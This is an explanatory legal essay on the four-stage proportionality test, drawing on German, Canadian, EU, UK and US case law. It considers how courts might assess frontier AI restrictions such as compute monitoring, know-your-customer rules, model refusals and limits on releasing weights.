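# Applying legal proportionality analysis to frontier AI safety restrictions

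## What is the four-stage proportionality test?

The proportionality test is a set of four questions that many courts use to decide whether a government may restrict a right. Few rights in modern constitutions are absolute, so a state may limit movement, speech, privacy or trade if it can justify doing so. The test gives judges an orderly way to examine that justification. According to *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008), nearly every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted the main elements of the test by the end of the 1990s, with the partial exception of the United States.

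The questions arise only once somebody has shown that a public measure interferes with a right. The government then has to defend the measure, and the judges take the questions in order. A measure that fails at any stage is unlawful, however well it does at the others. Courts use several names for the same four stages:

| Stage | What the court asks | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Is the purpose important enough to justify limiting a right? | Pressing and substantial objective |
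| Suitability | Does the restriction contribute to that purpose? | Rational connection |
| Necessity | Would a less restrictive measure achieve the purpose as well? | Minimal impairment; least restrictive means |
| Balancing | Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the right? | Fair balance; proportionality in the strict sense |

### A curfew, stage by stage

In April 2021 the German parliament passed a law imposing a night-time curfew against COVID-19. The curfew applied in any city or district where the seven-day total of new infections had exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days in a row. People there had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. or risk a fine. They could still go out to work, to deal with a medical emergency or to look after children, and until midnight they could exercise outdoors alone. The law lapsed on 30 June. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful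 constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021) summarises its ruling on challenges brought by several people, in which it applied all four stages of the test to the curfew.

The aim was to protect life and health and to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, which judges would readily accept. The court also checked whether parliament had sound grounds for believing the danger was real. Parliament had heard experts, the national public health institute had rated the risk to the population as very high, and nobody had produced reliable findings that the danger was minimal.

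Suitability is a low bar because the measure only has to be one that may help. The argument that a curfew would help against a virus was indirect. People infect one another indoors. Masks, distance and open windows reduce the risk, but officials can hardly enforce these precautions in private homes at night. A curfew prevents many evening visits, and the police can enforce it fairly easily.

The curfew passed the necessity stage by the same reasoning. A milder measure counts against the government only if it would work as well. Germany already limited private gatherings to one household plus one other person, and that limit on its own was plainly milder, but parliament had reason to think that people would ignore it after dark.

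The judges took full account of the curfew's severity only at the balancing stage, where they weighed the importance of the aim and the probability of achieving it against what people lost. They gave weight to the exceptions, the local trigger and the maximum duration of about two months, and upheld the law. They added that a state may consider extensive curfews only in situations of extreme danger.

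Changing a single fact would make the curfew fail at a different stage. If parliament had imposed it to stop evening protests against itself, it would fail at the first stage because its aim would be illegitimate. If people caught the disease only from contaminated water, the aim would be legitimate, but keeping people indoors would do nothing to achieve it. If a cheap test could show within a minute who was infectious, the curfew would still help, but it would fail at necessity because the state could confine only the infectious. If the illness were a common cold, it might well be true that no milder measure would work as well as a curfew, but a court would still strike the curfew down because the burden on people's freedom would far outweigh the benefit.

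From 1 April 2020, a stay-at-home rule in Bavaria allowed residents to leave home, at any hour, only for a weighty reason such as work, shopping, medical care or exercise. Sitting alone on a park bench did not count. The state's higher administrative court, VGH München, in *Unwirksamkeit der vorläufigen Ausgangsbeschränkungen zu Beginn der Corona-Pandemie* (2021), held the rule disproportionate because the exceptions were too narrow. Germany's Federal Administrative Court raised the same objection in November 2022, and the Bavarian government, in *Urteilsbegründung des Bundesverwaltungsgerichts zu vorläufigen Ausgangsbeschränkungen liegt jetzt vor* (2023), offered refunds to people it had fined for lingering outdoors alone or with their own household. The health minister, Klaus Holetschek, was reassured that the judges had not objected to stay-at-home orders as such. The problem was how the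 rule was drafted, rather than its aim or general method.

Quebec's night-time curfew also had a gap, but a court upheld it. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms reported in *Québec Superior Court dismisses appeal against Covid curfew* that the appeal judge acknowledged the curfew had no exception for peaceful political demonstrations, yet still found it justified. The centre had funded the challenge, so it had no reason to present the ruling favourably. Two courts can ask the same four questions about similar rules and reach opposite answers. Stone Sweet and Mathews describe proportionality as a procedure for analysing a conflict that does not determine the outcome.

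### Clear rules come first

Before the four stages begin, the government must show that its restriction rests on law that people can find and understand. The Canadian constitution requires any limit on a right to be "prescribed by law". According to the Department of Justice Canada's guide *Section 1*, statutes and regulations meet this requirement, but internal guidelines for officials do not. A government policy meets it if the body had authority to adopt the policy and the policy sets binding general rules, is precise enough for people to regulate their conduct by it, and is accessible to the public.

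Courts seldom strike down a rule for vagueness alone. Canadian courts ask whether the wording gives an "intelligible legal standard", and provisions rarely fail that test. The German curfew, with its fixed hours and numerical trigger, met the equivalent German requirement. Bavaria's rule had a defect in its publication rather than its wording. The state had first announced it in a ministerial bulletin under an emergency procedure whose conditions it had not met, so VGH München held that the rule had no effect until it appeared in the official law gazette on 7 April 2020. The rule would therefore have been without effect for its first week even if its content had been lawful.

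An AI restriction that relies on a secret threshold, or on a standard that exists only in an agency's internal guidance, would probably fail this condition. In that case, a court would not consider how dangerous the technology is.

### From Prussian police law to Bank Mellat

The third stage is the oldest in practice. German jurists of the late eighteenth century asked how far the police could interfere with people's natural freedom. "Police" then covered nearly everything the state did for public welfare and safety. Günther Heinrich von Berg answered that the police could restrict freedom only as far as a lawful goal required. Carl Gottlieb Svarez went further and called for something like balancing, weighted towards freedom, in which the hardship that the state averts must exceed the harm it does "by a wide margin". Svarez also drafted the Prussian legal code of 1794, which authorised the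 police to take "necessary measures" for public order.

Nearly a century later, judges used that word "necessary" to limit what the police could do. Stone Sweet and Mathews recount an 1886 case in which the police had ordered a landowner to remove a post at the edge of the property because passers-by might run into it. The Prussian Higher Administrative Court ruled that the police could require no more than a light on the post after dark. In the same year, it stopped the police from closing an entire shop whose owner sold brandy without a licence, since only the brandy sales were illegal.

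The necessity test is not enough on its own, as Rupprecht Krauss explained in a 1953 dissertation. If the state need only choose the mildest effective means, a trivial public interest can justify a severe loss of freedom whenever nothing milder would work. The common-cold curfew is an example. In 1958 the German constitutional court, ruling on a Bavarian pharmacy law, separated balancing from necessity for the first time and treated both as parts of one principle. Peter Lerche added another reason for balancing in 1961: a government can present almost any measure as necessary if it defines its purpose broadly enough.

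The Supreme Court of Canada adopted the four stages in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The Narcotic Control Act required a court that found someone in possession of a drug to presume that the person meant to sell it, unless they proved otherwise. David Oakes argued that this violated the right to be presumed innocent. The judges agreed, and then asked whether the government could justify the violation. They held that fighting the drug trade was important enough to justify limiting a right, but that it was irrational to presume that someone with a very small quantity meant to sell it. The law therefore passed the first stage and failed the second. The judges cited no foreign source for the test, but their version is so close to the German one that Stone Sweet and Mathews presume they knew it.

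The borders between the stages have shifted since *Oakes*. The Department of Justice Canada notes that, under later rulings, a legal presumption passes the second stage if it is a logical way of pursuing the legislature's goal, and judges consider its internal logic at a later stage. The law in *Oakes* might therefore fail at a different stage today. Most Canadian cases are decided at the necessity stage. The department counts only one Supreme Court case, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), in which a measure passed the first three stages but failed at balancing.

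British judges took the test from *Oakes* but at first left out its last part, balancing. A much-quoted 1999 formula had only three questions, and later rulings restored the fourth. Lawyers now cite Lord Reed's statement of the test in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), in which the UK Supreme Court struck down an order that shut an Iranian bank out of the UK's financial sector. Lord Reed dissented from that result, but according to *An ABC on proportionality* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013), the whole court approved his account of the principle.

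On necessity, Lord Reed asked whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". The alternative therefore doesn't have to be a perfect substitute, but the government can reject one that would gut the policy. He also repeated a warning by the American judge Harry Blackmun that any judge with a little imagination can think of something slightly milder. On balancing, Lord Reed counted the importance of the aim only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". When the feared harm is enormous, it is easy to overlook that it adds little weight to a rule that would barely reduce the danger.

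EU courts usually list three stages, not four. In *Fedesa*, a 1990 case about hormones in farming, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a ban was appropriate and necessary to achieve the legislation's legitimate objectives, whether the authorities had chosen the least onerous of the suitable measures, and whether the disadvantages were out of proportion to the aims. The court still required a legitimate aim, but treated it as a premise, so the three stages concern only the means.

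Courts still use the test in cases about public emergencies. In February 2026, a majority of Canada's Supreme Court held that Newfoundland and Labrador's pandemic travel ban limited the right to move within the country but was justified (Medicine Hat News, 2026).

### Four restrictions on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Developers train such a model by running an enormous calculation on thousands of specialised chips. The computing power used to train or run a model is called compute, and engineers often count it in arithmetic operations. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model. If someone can reach the model only through the developer's website or programming interface, the developer can monitor their use, refuse a request or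 close their account.

Governments and companies restrict frontier AI systems because they fear that people will use them to build weapons or attack computer networks, or that the systems will escape human control. Four kinds of restriction are at issue.

Compute monitoring applies to companies that own or rent out large numbers of chips, and to the developers who use them. They may not run a computation above a certain size without reporting it, keeping records or admitting inspectors. The purpose is to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model without the authorities' knowledge. Suitability is the hardest stage for this restriction to pass, because the amount of computation that went into a model is only an indirect measure of its danger, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount.

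Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where they are used to fight money laundering. Applied to AI, they require companies that sell compute or model access to verify customers' identities before serving them, so customers can no longer buy anonymously. The aim is to keep criminals and hostile states from renting compute or models they could not build themselves. A court would scrutinize necessity most closely, because sellers must identify every customer to find a few dangerous ones, and checking only large or sensitive purchases might be enough.

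A refusal is a decision by a model or its provider not to answer a request, or to pass it to a weaker model. A classifier, which is a smaller automated system, often makes the decision. The refusal denies the user something, such as laboratory instructions that would help a poisoner. Necessity is again the difficult stage, but for a different reason. A vaccine researcher may ask the same question as the poisoner, and a classifier that blocks both has produced a false positive by stopping a harmless request. The obvious milder alternative is vetted access, which gives verified users capabilities that the general public does not get. Constitutional rights usually bind the state, but many refusals are a company's own choice, a complication that arises less often with the other three restrictions.

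Limits on releasing model weights restrict developers who would otherwise publish them and, indirectly, everyone who would have downloaded them. The limits may ban publication entirely or allow it only after the developer passes tests or obtains permission. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can remove their safeguards. These limits are the hardest to assess at the balancing stage because researchers and small firms suffer a definite and immediate loss, while the harm being guarded against may never happen, or may happen once and be irreversible. Suitability is also a problem wherever people can already download comparable weights from another country.

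## When does a court apply the test, and how strictly?

A court asks the four questions only when a public authority has acted, or compelled somebody else to act, and its measure limits a right that a constitution or a human-rights treaty protects. Otherwise, the restriction may still be foolish or break some other law, but in most cases nobody can challenge it as disproportionate.

### Public and private restrictions

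Constitutional rights mainly protect people against the state. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they implement EU law. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds legislatures and governments. The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty that binds the 46 countries that have joined it. The test therefore does not normally apply when an AI company decides for itself to refuse questions about viruses, check its customers' passports or keep its weights secret. A frustrated customer can complain, sue for breach of contract or go to a competitor.

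This changes if the law requires the company to do these things. The company still copies the passport, but a public authority made the choice, and the customer can challenge the law behind it. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice applied the test even though telephone and internet companies stored the records, because an EU directive required them to. Informal pressure is harder to classify. If an official phones a developer and asks it not to publish a model, a court would consider whether the developer was really free to refuse.

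Some statutes also apply a proportionality test to private parties. *The case for replicable structured full proportionality analysis in all cases concerning fundamental rights* (Ramshaw, 2018) discusses *Akerman-Livingstone v Aster Communities* (2015), in which a tenant with a mental disorder resisted eviction. The UK's Equality Act allows a policy that disadvantages disabled people only if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The UK Supreme Court held that this required all four stages of the test, whereas a shorter version was enough for the Convention right to respect for one's home. One reason was that the Act binds private parties as well as public authorities. If an AI company used an identity check that some disabled people could not complete, a British court could ask the company to justify the check, but not its whole policy on refusals. Legislatures can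 also place duties on large private platforms, which matters most for refusals.

### The rights at stake

The second condition is easier to meet, because restrictions on frontier AI touch several rights at once.

| Right | Who might invoke it | EU Charter | European Convention | Canadian Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression, including receiving information | Developers who publish models; users who question them | Article 11 | Article 10 | Section 2(b) |
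| Scientific research | Researchers who need a model or its weights | Article 13 | Partly, through Article 10 | Partly, through section 2(b) |
| Privacy and personal data | Users and cloud customers who must identify themselves or accept monitoring | Articles 7 and 8 | Article 8 | Section 8, on searches and seizures |
| Business | Developers and cloud companies | Article 16 | None | None |
| Property | Owners of chips and models | Article 17 | Article 1 of Protocol 1 | None |

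Each document also sets the terms on which a state may limit these rights. Articles 8 to 11 of the Convention cover private life, religion and conscience, expression, and assembly. Each has a second paragraph that permits limits if they have a basis in law and are "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed purpose such as public safety. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter covers all the Charter's rights. It requires a limit to have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve a general interest or protect other people's rights. Section 1 of the Canadian Charter allows only reasonable limits that the government can "demonstrably" justify in a free and democratic society.

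The gaps in the table affect who can bring a rights claim and on what grounds. A cloud company whose only complaint is lost sales could bring one in the EU but not under the Canadian Charter. The EU claim would probably be weak, since EU judges accept a wide range of limits on the freedom to do business. A Canadian developer who wanted to publish a model would do better to argue from freedom of expression, which is one reason lawyers care whether model weights count as speech.

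### Who must prove what

Once the challenger has shown that the measure limits a protected right, the burden moves to the government. Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, argues that the Canadian version of the test gives priority to the right because the person who holds it does not have to prove the state wrong. In *Oakes*, the drug-possession case, Canada's Supreme Court required the government to prove its justification on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary standard in civil cases.

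In theory, this favors the challenger, because a developer would have to show only that a rule prevents it from publishing its model. The government would then have to justify the rule at every stage of the test.

In practice, much depends on how far judges defer to the legislature's or regulator's judgment. If they ask whether the government is right, the government has to prove its case, but if they ask only whether it is obviously wrong, the challenger has to show the obvious mistake, whatever the formal burden of proof. That is hard when the government or a rival company holds most of the evidence.

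### From "manifestly inappropriate" to "strictly necessary"

EU judges often ask only whether a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. They do this when the authorities have had to make complicated economic or technical choices, including in cases on farming and tobacco.

Two disputes about central banking show how light this review can be. In September 2012, during the euro crisis, the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it was ready to buy the government bonds of certain struggling member states. It believed that investors, fearing that the euro would break up, were demanding excessive interest from those states, and that its own interest-rate decisions were no longer having their normal effect there. Several groups of Germans, one with more than 11,000 signatories, argued that the bank had exceeded its powers, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European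 Union in *Gauweiler and Others* (2015).

The judges gave the bank "a broad discretion" because it had to make technical choices, forecasts and complex assessments. They did not treat other experts' disagreement with its analysis as a sufficient objection. They reasoned that monetary policy is usually controversial and that the bank only had to apply its expertise "with all care and accuracy". They dealt with balancing in a single sentence, stating that the bank had weighed the interests so as to prevent manifestly disproportionate disadvantages.

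Even with this discretion, the bank had to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons for its decision. So even under light review, an AI regulator that picked a compute threshold without recording why would risk losing in court.

The second case, *Weiss*, concerned actual purchases, worth about €1.5 trillion by May 2017, which the ECB made to bring inflation back up to just below 2%. The Court of Justice's press office summarised the ruling in *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018). The judges again looked only for manifest errors and found none in the bank's view that the purchases would help. They also found that the programme did not manifestly go beyond what was necessary, since key interest rates were already as low as they could go and the bank was already buying private assets. At the balancing stage, they noted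 that the bank had considered the risk of losses to national central banks.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had referred the case to the EU court in Luxembourg but refused to accept its answer. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), the German court objected that the EU court had looked only for "manifest" failings at every stage and had left out the weighing of conflicting interests, which it called the "key element" of the test. Without that weighing, it said, the review was "rendered meaningless". The EU judges had not weighed the programme's effects on savings, pensions, house prices or public debt, or whether it was keeping unviable companies afloat. Under the EU court's approach, the bank could choose any means it considered suitable, even if the benefits were slim and the collateral damage high.

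The German court declared that this part of the EU ruling was not binding in Germany. It objected that the ECB had neither assessed nor substantiated the proportionality of its bond purchases. Nobody could yet tell whether the purchases were disproportionate, and the court did not hold that they were.

The objection applies only partly to AI restrictions. The dispute was about whether the ECB had taken over powers that belonged to the member states. The Federal Constitutional Court conceded that such light review may well fit the EU court's usual practice in other fields, and noted that EU judges consider a measure's actual effects in cases about fundamental rights. Still, an AI agency with a technical mandate would be in much the same position as the ECB. If it had to show only that its rule was not obviously useless and that it had thought about the drawbacks, it would rarely lose a challenge.

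Privacy cases are at the strict end of the range. The EU's Court of Justice allows limits on the protection of personal data only as far as is "strictly necessary". The directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* made companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The judges accepted that these records could help the police investigate serious crime, but struck the directive down because it covered practically everyone in the EU, including people with no known link to crime, and did too little to restrict access to the records.

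A court could apply both standards to a single AI rule. Suppose a law makes cloud companies report any customer who trains a model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, and keep copies of the customer's identity documents for ten years. Judges would probably leave the threshold to the regulator, but would want to know why ten years was necessary.

English courts have also varied the strictness of the test, often less openly. Ramshaw describes a "flexible unstructured" version, common in cases about defence, public resources and housing, in which judges skip the separate stages and ask only whether a measure is proportionate. They tend to assume that Parliament has already struck the right balance. Ramshaw objects that litigants have to guess how closely a court will look, and that a court which presumes a law to be proportionate is hardly testing it. The usual defence of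 deference is that judges lack the expertise and the democratic mandate to make policy. The argument from expertise is a good reason to defer on whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but a much weaker one on whether that danger justifies the loss of a right, since regulators have no special expertise in that.

### Tiers of scrutiny in the United States

American judges do not usually work through the four stages. They first put a restriction into a category, and the category determines how demanding the review will be. In free-speech cases, they mainly ask whether the law targets speech because of its content. If so, they apply strict scrutiny, and the law usually fails. A law that burdens speech for some other reason gets intermediate scrutiny, and a law that affects no protected speech or other fundamental right gets rational-basis review, which almost any law survives. In *Free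 Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) set out all three tiers, which correspond to the four stages roughly as follows:

| Stage | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny | Rational-basis review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | A compelling interest | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech | Any legitimate interest |
| Suitability | A close fit between the law and its aim | The government would achieve its aim less effectively without the law | A rational link, on any facts that one can reasonably conceive |
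| Necessity | The least restrictive means | No substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | No counterpart |
| Balancing | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart |

Jackson matches the first three stages to the American tiers in much the same way, and treats balancing as an additional stage that courts in Canada, Germany and Israel apply. Without balancing, a judge applying strict scrutiny could still reject a curfew against the common cold by holding that preventing colds is not a compelling interest. The judge would find it harder to reject a law that addressed a grave danger but reduced it only slightly, if no milder measure would reduce it as much.

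Some American lawyers think that American law already includes the missing stage, or should. Fallon (2007), in *Strict Judicial Scrutiny*, argues that strict scrutiny is best understood as a proportionality inquiry, at least when a law would reduce a risk without eliminating it. On this view, judges must ask whether the law's benefits justify its burdens, given that milder alternatives would be less effective. Nearly every AI restriction is a law of this kind. Justice Stephen Breyer linked intermediate scrutiny to proportionality in a 2012 opinion, and Sigalet, in *American Rights Jurisprudence Through Canadian Eyes*, counts Breyer and Jackson among those who want American courts to follow Canada's example.

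Jackson traces the American preference for categories partly to two decisions with bad reputations. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. Lawyers who disliked those results looked for rules that would leave judges less discretion.

The tiers have not removed that discretion, because a court still has to choose which tier applies. In *Paxton*, three courts chose three different tiers for a Texas law that required pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeal court applied rational-basis review and found the law acceptable. The U.S. Supreme Court decided that both had used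 the wrong tier, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Know-your-customer rules for AI also require identity checks, so a challenge to them could begin with the same argument over which tier applies.

### TikTok v. Garland

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) shows how American judges treat a government's prediction of harm. In 2024 Congress banned distributing or maintaining the video app TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025, unless its U.S. operations were free of Chinese control. Congress feared that China would force the app's owner, ByteDance, to hand over data on 170 million American users, and then use it for blackmail and espionage.

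The judges were not sure that the law limited freedom of speech, because it regulated who could control a company, not the content of the videos. They assumed that it did. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought that it clearly did. The judges then applied intermediate scrutiny, because protecting users' data has nothing to do with what the users say. Rules on compute raise a similar question about whether they limit speech, since they regulate the use of chips and don't mention speech.

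TikTok hardly disputed how much data it collected or what China could do with it, but argued that China was "unlikely" to demand the data because it had better ways of getting such information. The judges replied that they owed "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, and that legislators often have to act before complete evidence is available. They found it enough that Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, including China's years of effort to build large datasets on Americans, even if China had never used ByteDance in this way. Other courts vary widely in how much evidence of a future harm they demand.

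The court also rejected the company's milder alternatives, which included disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security agreement it had negotiated with the government in 2021 and 2022, because intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the least restrictive means. The judges acknowledged that TikTok was a "distinctive and expansive outlet for expression" for its users, but they never weighed what those users would lose against the probability that China would demand the data, as the fourth stage would have required.

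A stricter tier of scrutiny might not have changed the result. The appeal court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that intermediate scrutiny was the right standard, but he found the government's interest compelling and the law suitably tailored. He also worried that arguments about tiers can "do more to obscure than to clarify" the real constitutional question.

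The ruling is a less reliable guide to other technologies than its deferential language suggests. The judges had only a week after the hearing to decide, and they stressed that their analysis was narrow. They relied on TikTok's scale, the sensitivity of its data and its exposure to a foreign adversary, and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

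## How much evidence of a future harm do courts require?

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law based on a prediction about what China might do with the app's data. Restrictions on frontier AI also depend on predictions, since much of the harm that governments fear has not happened. Some courts accept a reasonable inference, while others require new scientific data or facts that point to a particular attack. The standard of evidence affects every stage of the analysis after the first, because judges need some idea of the danger to decide whether a measure would help and whether a milder one would be enough.

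### Incomplete science and hypothetical risks

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a serious risk before science has settled how large it is. It comes from environmental law. EU law has extended it to public health and consumer safety (Garnett and Parsons, 2017, *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*).

In a February 2000 communication, the European Commission explained how it meant to use the precautionary principle. Officials should first identify a possible harm and assess it scientifically, as far as the data allow. If they are still uncertain, they may act, but the measure has to be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures. They should also compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, review the measure as new data arrive, and decide who has to produce the missing evidence. On this account,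 a government that relies on the principle must still meet the proportionality test, but it can begin the test with incomplete science.

The leading EU case is about antibiotics in animal feed. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, withdrew permission to use four antibiotics, including Pfizer's virginiamycin, to make farm animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance on to bacteria in people, so that related medicines would stop working. The evidence for this was incomplete. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

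Pfizer asked for the ban to be suspended while its case was pending. A judge refused in 1999 because the transfer of resistance could not be ruled out and its consequences would be very serious, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2002 the Court of First Instance, then the lower of the EU's two main courts, rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by the UN's environment agency, UNEP.

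*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment, quotes the two limits the court set. The authorities did not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", and they did not have to wait for patients to fall ill. But they could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The court let the Council depart from its advisers' conclusion because the Council had given scientific reasons. An AI regulator with inconclusive test results could therefore rely on *Pfizer*, but one that had run no tests and consulted no research would have trouble doing so.

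Fifteen years later, Italy relied on precaution with much less success in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fidenato and Others* (2017). The case concerned Italy's ban on growing MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised in 1998. Italy sent the Commission studies by two national research institutes and asked for an emergency ban. The Commission saw no urgency, so in July 2013 Italy imposed its own. In September the European Food Safety Authority reported finding no new scientific evidence in the Italian documents to justify emergency measures. Italian prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato and two other growers with planting the maize anyway, and the growers challenged the ban.

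EU legislation allowed emergency measures against an authorised product only if it was "evident" that the product was likely to pose a serious risk. The judges held that the precautionary principle could be used to interpret this condition but not to relax it. To restrict MON 810, Italy needed new evidence, based on reliable scientific data, of a significant risk that clearly endangered health or the environment. The EU's general precautionary rule for food sets a lower threshold, allowing officials to act provisionally if an assessment has identified a possible harm and the science remains uncertain. The judges explained that the thresholds differ because the general rule also covers products that have never gone through an authorisation procedure, whereas MON 810 had.

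The wording of an AI statute could matter just as much. Suppose a law lets an agency withdraw an approved model only when a serious risk is evident. General uncertainty about AI would not be enough to justify withdrawal. The agency would need information it lacked when it approved the model, such as a test showing a new ability. Legislators who want the agency to be able to act on weaker evidence will have to say so in the statute.

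Governments sometimes use scientific doubt as an excuse for doing nothing. For decades, criminal groups and others dumped, buried and burned waste in a part of Campania, in southern Italy, where about 2.9 million people live. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), residents complained that the state had failed to protect them, and the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated their right to life. The court found the risk to life serious, genuine and ascertainable, and held that the state had a duty to act even though nobody could prove that the pollution had made a particular resident ill.

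A government might cite *Cannavacciuolo* to show that it had a duty to regulate AI. The comparison is imperfect because the Italian authorities knew that the waste was there, and its effect on individual people was uncertain. In disputes over AI, the two sides often disagree about whether the hazard exists at all. Even if the government had a duty to act, the measure it chose might not be proportionate.

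### Reasoned apprehension of harm

Canada's Supreme Court asked for "cogent and persuasive" evidence in *Oakes* but soon accepted less, as *Proportionality and precaution* (Friedman and Sangiuliano, 2025) recounts. In *Irwin Toy*, a challenge to a ban on advertising aimed at children under 13, the court held that judges should not replace a legislature's reasonable estimate with their own. In *Butler*, an obscenity case, it let the state criminalise material on a "reasoned apprehension of harm", although the research could not establish that the material caused harm.

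The best-known use of that phrase comes from an election case. In a general election, Canadian law let groups other than parties and candidates spend at most $150,000 on advertising nationally and $3,000 in any one district. Stephen Harper, who later became prime minister, argued that this violated freedom of expression. The government feared that rich groups would otherwise dominate the debate, but had no proof that elections without the limits would be unfair.

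In *Harper v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the limits by six votes to three, with Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin among the dissenters. According to the headnote, the majority reasoned that because electoral unfairness is difficult to measure, a reasoned apprehension that it would follow was sufficient. The majority also noted that the limits still let groups convey their message.

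This is a lower standard than proof, but a government can still fail it. In *Thomson Newspapers*, the court struck down a ban on publishing opinion polls shortly before an election. The government had argued that inaccurate polls might mislead voters. The court said this harm was not within Canadians' everyday knowledge or experience, so common sense could not make up for the missing evidence. Yet in *Bryan*, the court relied on logic and common sense to uphold a ban on reporting early election results to voters elsewhere in the country.

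Friedman and Sangiuliano find it hard to explain why one fear was speculative and the other wasn't. They quote the legal scholar Guy Davidov, who complains that for judges, deference is "powerful when they want it, meaningless when they don't". The criticism seems fair in these two cases. For AI, *Thomson Newspapers* is probably the more important precedent. Most people can form a view about whether money distorts elections, but few can judge how much a chatbot would add to a poisoner's skills, so a government would need expert evidence for that.

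Mondaq's *Plastics ban survives for now* reports that Canada's Federal Court of Appeal has also accepted a reasoned apprehension of harm outside rights cases, as a threshold for using the federal criminal law power. If Canada's parliament based an AI law on that power, it could need enough evidence to meet this threshold even if no one claimed that the law infringed rights.

The Supreme Court considered uncertain harms again in February 2026, when it ruled on Newfoundland and Labrador's pandemic travel ban. On 29 April 2020, the province's chief medical officer barred non-residents from entering, with narrow exceptions. Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, asked to join her family there after her mother's sudden death. The province refused, then let her in ten days later.

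Several parties asked the judges to make the precautionary principle part of the *Oakes* test. According to *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), an account of the case by the Canadian law firm BLG, the majority declined. They held that the test was already flexible enough, since courts give governments considerable deference on complex policy when the science is unsettled. The judges disagreed about which Charter clause protects travel between provinces, but all nine found the ban justified.

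The majority, quoted in Medicine Hat News, mentioned "a lack of concrete medical and scientific evidence" early in the pandemic. The province had to act quickly while deaths were rising, its health system had limited capacity, and many residents were vulnerable. The judges refused to assess its decision with hindsight. However, the province had not relied on uncertainty alone. The trial judge had heard expert testimony on whether self-isolation after arrival would be enough, and York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026) reports that he found no less restrictive measure would have been an effective substitute.

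Labelle Eastaugh argues in *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights* that Canadian courts should apply only the weakest version of the principle in rights cases, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not prevent the state from acting. The majority in *Taylor* took a position close to this. Calling a measure precautionary gives the government no advantage, and the measure must still pass each stage of the proportionality test.

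*Taylor* would help a government most if it had to restrict a model within days of discovering a dangerous ability. It would give much weaker support to a permanent licensing scheme that a legislature had debated for two years, because a government that has had time to gather evidence can hardly justify acting without it. BLG's lawyers read the ruling to mean that travel bans will generally be unjustifiable outside a crisis.

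### Evidence for the whole of a restriction

A government may have excellent evidence of a danger and still lose in court because its rule goes further than the evidence supports. That happened in the Supreme Court of Canada's *RJR-MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1995), in which two tobacco companies challenged a law that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and required unattributed health warnings. Smoking was clearly harmful, but nobody could measure exactly how advertising affected that harm.

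The court accepted that the ban was rationally connected to reducing smoking, but struck it down at the necessity stage. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's summary of the ruling, the government had not shown that a total ban would reduce smoking more than a partial one, or that anonymous warnings worked better than attributed ones. It had studied alternatives to a total ban before legislating but refused to disclose the results, which suggested that they did not help its case. Parliament then passed a narrower law, which the Supreme Court of Canada upheld in *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI-MacDonald Corp* (2007).

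*Harper* and *RJR-MacDonald* are easier to reconcile than *Bryan* and *Thomson Newspapers*. In both advertising cases, the government was uncertain how advertising influences people. But the election law in *Harper* let groups advertise up to a limit, whereas the tobacco law in *RJR-MacDonald* banned nearly all tobacco advertising, and the government withheld what it knew about milder options. An AI regulator may be unable to measure the probability of a catastrophe, but it can usually test whether a narrower rule would work, and judges are likely to be less forgiving if it hasn't tried to do so.

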